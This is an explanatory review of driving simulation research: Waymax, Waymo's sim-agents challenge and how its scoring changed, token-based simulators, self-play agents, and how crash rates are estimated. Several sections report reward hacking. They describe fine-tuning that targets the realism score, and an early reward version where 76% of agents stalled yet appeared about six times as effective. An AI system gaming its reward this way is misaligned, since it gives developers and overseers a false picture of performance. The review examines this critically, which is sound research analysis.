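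Playback is nearly useless in scenes chosen for conflict. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the self-driving car a new path in 2,636 scenes from the nuPlan dataset, so that other road users would have to react. They kept only conflicts that reasonable drivers could avoid. With playback, the self-driving car was in a collision in 83% of these scenes.

IDM traffic can also produce misleading rankings. When Peng and colleagues replayed the human driver's movements among IDM agents on nuPlan, the drive scored 75.9 out of 100, below the 83.2 of a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner. Among agents that had learned from data, the ranking reversed, with the human drive scoring 94.3 and the planner 88.5.

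Charraut and colleagues at Valeo found another fault in Waymax's version of IDM. By default, its cars continue in a straight line when they reach the end of their recorded path, whatever the shape of the road. Parked cars and cars waiting at a light start at the end of their path, so they may drive off. The team considered this too unrealistic and left IDM traffic out of its experiments. If the 2023 tests used the same defaults, some of the collisions in IDM traffic may also have been artefacts.

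These faults matter more for estimating a crash rate than for comparing two planners in the same traffic. The IDM-trained planner did worse than the other planner in both tests, so training among cars that always yield looks like a bad idea even if all four collision rates are inaccurate.

Montali and colleagues had wanted agents that would react to other vehicles, unlike playback, but yield less readily than IDM agents. Symphony was an attempt to build such agents, but Fu and colleagues did not train or test a planner among learned agents. Their experiment therefore shows a need for more realistic traffic, but not whether learned agents would meet it.

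### What Waymax leaves out

Waymax supplies only playback and IDM for the surrounding traffic, despite the "several learned and hard-coded behavior models" promised in the paper's abstract. Researchers who want learned agents have to provide their own.

Fu and colleagues also chose not to simulate sensors, because they consider driving policy mainly a problem of behaviour rather than perception. A planner in Waymax never has to deal with a pedestrian the cameras missed, unless the researcher adds such errors. Waymo simulates sensors with other tools, such as its World Model, which generates lidar-like point clouds (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can also use it to replay a drive with different actions, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded.

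The team also did not test any of its planners on a real road. Fu and colleagues call the gap between simulated and real performance an "important limitation" of any simulator, even one that starts from real scenes. The Valeo team's results give some idea of the difficulty, because its planners did worse on recordings from a dataset they had not trained on. A planner trained on WOMD completed 97.3% of WOMD scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, but only 87.7% of nuPlan scenes. One trained on nuPlan completed 95.3% of nuPlan scenes but only 76.8% of WOMD scenes. Training on both datasets largely solved the problem for those two, with 96.2% on WOMD and 95.4% on nuPlan, but those results don't show how well a planner would do on a dataset it had not trained on.

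### Later planners in Waymax

Waymax is still in use. *V-Max* added a complete training system for reinforcement learning, support for other datasets and a check for red-light violations, which Waymax lacked. In playback traffic, the V-Max team's best planner completed 97.4% of WOMD scenes after 36 hours of training on a single GPU. The recorded human drivers completed 98.1%, and their failures came from errors in the data. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which also uses Waymax, describes tests with both IDM and playback traffic.

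Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used Waymax as an outside test of planners they had trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. They trained the planners by self-play, in which copies of one model drive all the moving vehicles and learn without human examples. Among Waymax's IDM cars, the better planner collided in 2.20% of scenes. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system whose results the researchers were trying to approach, collided in 0.43%. This is already lower than the 0.61% collision rate of the recorded human drives, where inaccurate boxes sometimes overlap, so the test has little room left to distinguish the best planners.

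The team then examined 56 failures, including cases where the car left the road. In 20%, another vehicle had appeared in front of the planner's car or inside it, a simulation fault. In 14%, a vehicle ahead or from the side braked and the planner's car hit it. In 11%, the planner's car moved into an occupied lane and the vehicle in that lane ran into the car.

Sisask and colleagues concluded that their planners relied too much on the cooperation of other vehicles, much as Fu and colleagues had suspected of the planner trained among IDM cars. A separate test on the Tartu map suggests how this happens. The team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the planner drove both cars, and they never crashed. But in 59% of the encounters, the main-road car gave way despite having priority. When the team hid the side-road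 car's yield line, only one outcome changed. The copies had learned to avoid one another, but not to follow the priority rule as human drivers would expect.

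## 2024 to 2026: rising realism scores and the evidence on safety

Waymo ran the challenge again in 2024 and 2025. It held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards "fully active", according to its *Challenges* page, and researchers still submit entries. The best published scores rose from 0.517 in May 2023 to almost 0.79 in 2026, partly because simulators improved and partly because Waymo changed the scoring.

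### Changes in the scoring

For 2025, Waymo added a tenth measurement, which records whether a vehicle ran a red light, and limited the time-to-collision measurement to vehicles. It also smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration and began checking for collisions using capsule shapes, which fit real vehicles better than boxes.

The weights are different too. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights as 0.25 each for collisions and road departures, 0.10 each for time to collision and distance to the nearest object, and 0.05 for each of the other six components. Collisions and road departures therefore make up half of the composite score, compared with just over a third in 2023. Recent simulators score above 0.95 on both but only about 0.4 on speed and acceleration, so the new weights raise their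 totals. With the 2023 weights, the component scores of the paper's model, SMART-R1, would give a composite of about 0.70 instead of 0.786.

The table shows how much the scale has changed. The 2025 figures for constant velocity and the recorded truth come from Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) recalculated the figure for MVTE, the 2023 winner, in *RLFTSim*, assuming that MVTE never ran a red light.

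| Simulator | 2023, original | 2023, corrected | 2025 scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.238 | 0.287 | 0.399 |
| MVTE | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.747 |
| Recorded truth | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.833 |

The constant-velocity agent's realism score rose by 0.16 in two years. On the 2025 scale, the best simulators score about 0.04 higher than the 2023 winner and slightly less than 0.05 below the recordings.

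### Predicting movement as tokens

Most of the leading entries borrow the method of language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. SMART, the model that many of them build on, cuts recorded paths into half-second pieces and groups them into a fixed set of typical movements, which serve as its tokens. It uses the map and all the agents' past movements to calculate the probability of each token for each agent. It then draws one token per agent, moves all the agents and repeats. In the merging example, if the tokens that slow the car on the main lane had a total probability of 0.7, its driver would begin to yield in about seven out of ten rollouts.

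Training maximizes the probability that the model gives to the recorded tokens. This objective is close to the challenge's ideal score, which Waymo could not calculate for simulators in general. Each agent draws its token without access to the others' draws, which fits the rule that the self-driving car and its neighbours must not share their next moves. But each agent chooses half a second of movement at a time, while the 2023 rules called for a new decision every tenth of a second. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may make agents slower to react in fast-changing traffic.

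SMART is first trained in open loop, so its errors compound like those of any cloned driver. A 2025 paper co-written by Maximilian Igl, Symphony's first author, addresses this by letting the model drive during training. At each step, the method picks whichever of the model's most probable tokens ends closest to the recorded path, and the model then learns to make these corrections itself. Pei and colleagues report SMART's score as 0.7814 before this closed-loop fine-tuning and 0.7846 after.

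The leading published entries now have nearly equal scores. *AutoWorld* (2026), which learns only by imitation, reached 0.7865. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, and *AutoWorld* lists RLFTSim at 0.7857. Ahmadi and colleagues put the standard error of such a score at about 0.0003 on the full validation set, so chance could explain some of the ranking at the top. Agents with high scores can still collide often. On the nuPlan dataset, AutoWorld's agents had a collision rate of 8.14%, although the next-best method's was 23.91%.

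### Training on the score itself

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim both start from SMART and use the composite score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Because the score does not account for the order of events and is barely affected by rare ones, a model could learn to raise its score without driving more like a person.

In one stage of SMART-R1's training, the model simulates a scene and Waymo's scoring method rates the result. Training makes the chosen tokens more probable if the rating is above 0.77, roughly the average before this stage, and less probable if it is below. To keep the model close to human driving, Pei and colleagues add a penalty that grows as its token probabilities move away from their values before this stage, then follow with a second round of supervised training on the recordings.

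The gain over closed-loop fine-tuning alone was 0.0012. About 60% of it came from road departures, one of the two measurements with the largest weight, while the likelihoods for speed and distance to the nearest object fell very slightly. The distance between the recorded path and the closest rollout is a partial check, because it is not part of the reward. It improved from 1.31 to 1.29 metres on the test set. In a smaller comparison on 2% of the validation scenes, it worsened from 1.40 to 1.42 metres, even though the composite score rose from 0.7734 to 0.7746. A second supervised round without reinforcement learning lowered the composite to 0.7730, so the extra training alone does not seem to explain the gain. These validation differences are small for a sample of fewer than 1,000 scenes.

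RLFTSim addresses a technical difficulty with this kind of reward. The composite score is a single number for a whole set of rollouts, so it gives no indication of which rollouts were good. Ahmadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, calculate the score again with each rollout left out in turn:

reward for rollout i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without rollout i

Suppose there are four rollouts. Removing any one of the first three leaves a score of 0.78, while removing the fourth leaves 0.74. The average of these four scores is 0.77, so the first three rollouts each get −0.01 and the fourth gets +0.03. The fourth might be the only rollout in which the driver yielded, as the real driver did. The method therefore rewards a rollout for containing something the others lack.

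Using the composite score as the reward raised SMART's score on the validation set from 0.7804 to 0.7830. The team also tried simpler rewards. Penalising only collisions and road departures lowered the composite score to 0.7786, and rewarding closeness to the recorded path left it almost unchanged. The comparison suggests that the composite captures more than crash avoidance, but it is somewhat circular, because the composite was both the best reward and the measure used to compare them. The closest rollouts were slightly further from the recordings, at 1.315 metres instead of 1.302. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score "a proxy for realism" and suggest that its levelling-off may partly reflect faults in the score.

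Neither team's main experiments put an unfamiliar planner among the fine-tuned agents, so they don't show whether the agents react to one more realistically. The gains are also too small to suggest that either model was exploiting its reward in an extreme way. Lu and colleagues describe an example of such exploitation with a different reward, which was meant to make agents drive more slowly on request. In an early version, 76% of the agents stalled, yet by the reward alone that version looked about six times as effective as the final model. The team found the fault by also checking how many agents had stopped and how fast the rest were driving.

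### A higher score with more collisions

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) compared the fine-tuned SMART model, which had trained on the whole of WOMD, with agents that had learned mainly from one another. These agents trained by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. An agent earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. One version used no human driving data. For another, the team first trained a small model to imitate human driving from 30 minutes of recordings, then penalised the self-play agent whenever its choices moved away from that model's.

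The table gives the results on 10,000 scenes that none of the models had trained on. "Among copies" means one model drove everyone, while in playback it drove only the self-driving car. A collision counts as at-fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. A scene counts as completed if the car reached the recorded destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Agent | Composite | Collisions among copies (%) | Collisions in playback (%) | At fault in playback (%) | Off-road in playback (%) | Completed in playback (%) |
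|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, fine-tuned | 0.755 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play only | 0.680 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |

SMART had the best composite score but the highest collision rate and the lowest completion rate. Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that an agent that resembles recorded drivers is not necessarily safe or competent.

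The comparison is not entirely even because the team gave the self-play agents their destination, taken from the end of each recording, while SMART in its standard form does not receive one. This probably explains much of the gap in completion. It may also have raised the self-play agents' composite scores, since challenge entrants receive no information about the future. Playback also puts SMART at a disadvantage, because an agent that takes a different turn from the recorded driver meets traffic that cannot adjust to it. That disadvantage does not apply when copies of SMART drive every car, but its collision rate in that setting was still 30 times that of the agents with human data.

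The gap also narrowed in difficult traffic. The self-play agents did much better than SMART in ordinary scenes, but in the 200 scenes where the self-driving car's path crossed the most other paths, the at-fault collision rate was 2.6% for the self-play agent with 30 minutes of human data and 2.7% for SMART.

One reading of the study is that the composite score is a poor measure of safety. Under the 2025 weights, a collision rate of 6% lowers a simulator's score by only about 0.015, half of SMART's lead over the second agent. The score also counts a light tap and a severe crash the same. Among the at-fault collisions of agents trained by self-play alone, 23.3% changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for those trained with human data. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a test that counts collisions,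 road departures and traffic violations among all moving agents, because the official score mainly measures how closely selected agents in each scene resemble the log.

The other reading is that the score measures human likeness, as Waymo intended, which is separate from competence. Results from the agents trained by self-play alone support this reading. They finished almost every scene but drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, taking 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the agents trained with human data. They rightly scored lowest. Adding human data raised the score and cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, so realism and safety improved together among the self-play agents.

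The two readings are partly compatible. A planner should be safer than the average driver, while the simulated road users around it should make the same kinds of mistakes as people, and as often. But people do not crash in 6% of nine-second drives, so SMART's collisions are unrealistic as well as unskilled, and a measure of human likeness should penalise them heavily.

Whiteson, Cornelisse and others also wrote *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which adapts a driving model to a new city through self-play on local maps and starting positions. The paper measures realism with the challenge's score and explains the extra weight on collisions by calling them "safety-critical failures". In 2025, Whiteson co-organised a workshop on data-driven driving simulation.

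### The case for reliable agents

A year before the self-play study, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) argued in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* that simulated agents must above all behave as the designer intends. An agent meant to drive normally should not crash by accident, and one meant to cause near misses should do so reliably. They reported that the top two entries in the 2024 challenge collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%.

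Suppose a planner would cause one collision in 1,000 scenes in reality, but faulty simulated agents cause another 50. An engineer would then have 51 collisions to investigate, 50 of them simulator errors, and these false collisions would hide small improvements to the planner.

The agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained by self-play reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 new scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%. Still, at least one agent failed in almost 9% of the scenes, and the team estimated that the agents crashed about once every 30 minutes. The tests left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and the team said it was unclear how closely the agents resembled real drivers.

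That last point is the main weakness of the argument. Montali and colleagues had objected to pruning collisions because real drivers get distracted, and a planner tested only among dependable agents would never meet such a driver. Reliability does not rule out mistakes, however, because a designer could deliberately add inattentive drivers at a known rate. Engineers could then tell an intended mistake from a software fault, though the right rate is difficult to know.

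### From realistic scenes to a crash rate

A developer can estimate how often a planner would crash by simulating many scenes and dividing the number of crashes by the number of scenes. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of crashes, so 100 crashes give an error of about 10%.

Crashes are rare enough to make this demanding. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human crash rate of one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, and one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States as a whole. At 40 km/h, an eight-second scene covers about 90 metres. A planner that matched the San Francisco figure would crash once in about 280,000 scenes, and an estimate with a 10% error would take 28 million. A fast simulator can run that many, but more runs only make the estimate converge on the crash rate in the simulator. Whether this matches the real one depends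 on how other road users behave:

crash rate = Σ f(b) × c(b)

Here f(b) is how often the planner meets a behaviour b, and c(b) is the probability that it then crashes. If one driver in 10,000 doesn't notice a merging car, and the planner crashes in half of those encounters, this adds one crash per 20,000 merges. If the simulated drivers always notice, the estimate omits those crashes, however many merges the developer simulates.

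The omission would barely change the composite score. Even if the missing behaviour reduced the score of one scene in 10,000 from 1 to 0, the average would fall by 0.0001, less than the standard error of a leaderboard score. The recordings may also contain no real crashes to compare with the simulated ones, because ordinary driving at the San Francisco crash rate would produce only about 0.16 crashes in the 44,920 test scenes.

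Developers can make rare behaviour more common in simulation and then give each resulting crash less weight. If inattentive drivers appear 100 times as often as in reality, each crash they cause counts as one hundredth of a crash. This saves a lot of computing, but the correction depends on an accurate estimate of how often real drivers are inattentive. *UniGen*, a 2024 paper by Whiteson, his Latent Logic co-founder João Messias and others, is part of the research on generating scenarios that are rare in recordings.

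The challenge's ranking is also based on eight-second scenes and may not hold for longer drives. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) ran the challenge with SUMO, a traditional rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. SUMO scored 0.653, well below the leading learned models. In 60-second simulations, however, it kept collisions and road departures low, while the learned simulators became less stable as their errors built up.

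### Waymo's record on real roads

Waymo's challenge page calls testing in simulation "a key ingredient" in developing self-driving cars. It describes engineers changing the software and checking how a recorded scene would have played out. The page gives no composite score at which a simulator is good enough to use for approving new software.

More direct evidence comes from real roads, where Waymo's own published analyses find that its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These analyses measure the whole service, including the sensors, the planner and the choice of where to drive, so they give little indication of how much the simulated agents contributed. None of the papers discussed here links a challenge score to a crash rate on real roads, and the 2026 self-play study lists the step from simulated tests to real driving as an open question.

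The challenge's ten measurements include running a red light, but a self-driving car could also fail in ways they do not cover. It might enter a road closed for construction, or try to get around police officers who are holding back traffic.
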